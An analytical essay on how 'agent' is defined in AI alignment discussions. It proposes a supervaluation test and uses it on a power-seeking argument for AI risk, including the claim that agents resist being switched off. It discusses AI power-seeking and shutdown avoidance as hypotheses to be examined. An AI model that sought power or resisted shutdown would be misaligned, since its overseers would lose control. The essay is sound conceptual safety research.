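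Several commenters disagree. One thinks the standard theory, on which an ideal agent maximises expected value, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory can be found, as there was for space and time before Einstein. Another argues that if we don't understand minds in general, we can't tell which parts of an AI system will survive once it starts modifying itself. A third wants to design AI with the clarity of a nuclear engineer, who can predict a power plant's output and prepare for its failures.

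These commenters want to know how agents work, not where the boundary of agency lies, and we could understand how agents work very well and still have borderline cases. One participant makes this distinction, saying that agents are easy to point out, that the category has edge cases "like all other categories", and that a very precise definition is probably neither possible nor necessary for safety. Someone responds with a long list of candidates, including a thermostat, a cell membrane, Amazon and the United Kingdom. A reply calls the thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent" and suggests discussing the relevant properties of particular systems instead.

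*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three requirements for an AI system to count as an agent. The system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Bent then grades the systems that qualify on five dimensions. This is an improvement because it separates the question of whether a system is an agent from questions of degree.

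A continuous measure doesn't remove the borderline cases. Bent requires actions to alter the environment "meaningfully and persistently", and admits that language models with tool access and systems that recommend films or products are hard to classify. Bent also excludes older expert systems partly because they can't learn, yet includes a robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience.

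The software developer Simon Willison settled on a different definition in the same year. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he wrote that an agent built on a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program that does this for one task and then retains nothing is an agent under Willison's definition but not under Bent's. A year later, Lassiter and Bent still found no widely accepted definition.

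*"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* suggests keeping track of the definitions of "agency" instead of choosing one. It draws on a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, who argues that cognitive scientists often introduce a paper with a grand concept such as working memory and then measure something much narrower. He recommends cataloguing the definitions that researchers actually use. Alignment researchers sometimes use "agency" in the sense of reinforcement learning (training by reward), sometimes in a biological sense and sometimes in a philosophical one. Some of these are different senses of the word rather than more precise versions of a single sense, so a catalogue would have to distinguish the two cases.

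### A test for claims about agents

With such a catalogue, we could use supervaluation to tell when we need to define "agent". If a claim about agents is true on every admissible way of making the term precise, we can rely on it without choosing a definition. If it is true on only some, we have to say which definition we mean.

Once somebody switches an agent off, it can do nothing more towards its goal. This is true of thermostats, chess programs and people with pacemakers, so we can use the claim however broadly or narrowly we define "agent". But the claim that every agent will try to avoid being switched off is false if thermostats or chess programs are agents, so anyone who makes it needs to say what kind of system they mean.

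Claims about *all* agents are easiest to check on the most generous sharpening, because it includes every system that the stricter ones include. Claims that *some* agents do something are easiest to check on the strictest sharpening. When it is unclear whether a sharpening is admissible, it is safer to include it. Epistemicists can use the test too, because a claim that holds for every place the boundary might be also holds for its actual location.

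*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sets out a simple safety argument that we can try. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically:

1. Transformative AI will be agentic.
2. Agentic transformative AI will seek power.
3. So transformative AI will seek power.

The table gives three things that "agentic" could mean, with some rough judgements about the two premises.

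| What "agentic" means | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes many steps towards a goal that someone gives it | Almost certain, since AI systems already do this | Unclear, since it may finish the task and stop |
| Pursues a goal for months and gets round most obstacles | Likely, since such systems would be very useful | Plausible, since money and computing power would help with most such goals |
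| Forms and revises its own goals without being asked | Unclear, since people may prefer systems that wait for instructions | Plausible, for the same reason |

Each premise is open to doubt on at least one of the three meanings, so the argument fails the test as it stands. A reader could easily accept the first premise in the first meaning and the second premise in the third, but then the conclusion wouldn't follow.

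That doesn't refute the argument. Its conclusion doesn't mention agents, so the argument works if any one meaning of "agentic" makes both premises true. The middle meaning looks most promising. We could then drop the word "agentic" and argue that transformative AI will pursue goals for months and get round most obstacles, and that systems which do so will seek power. We would also need to replace "seek power" with something more specific, because a program that asks for more disk space and one that takes over a bank both seek power to some extent.
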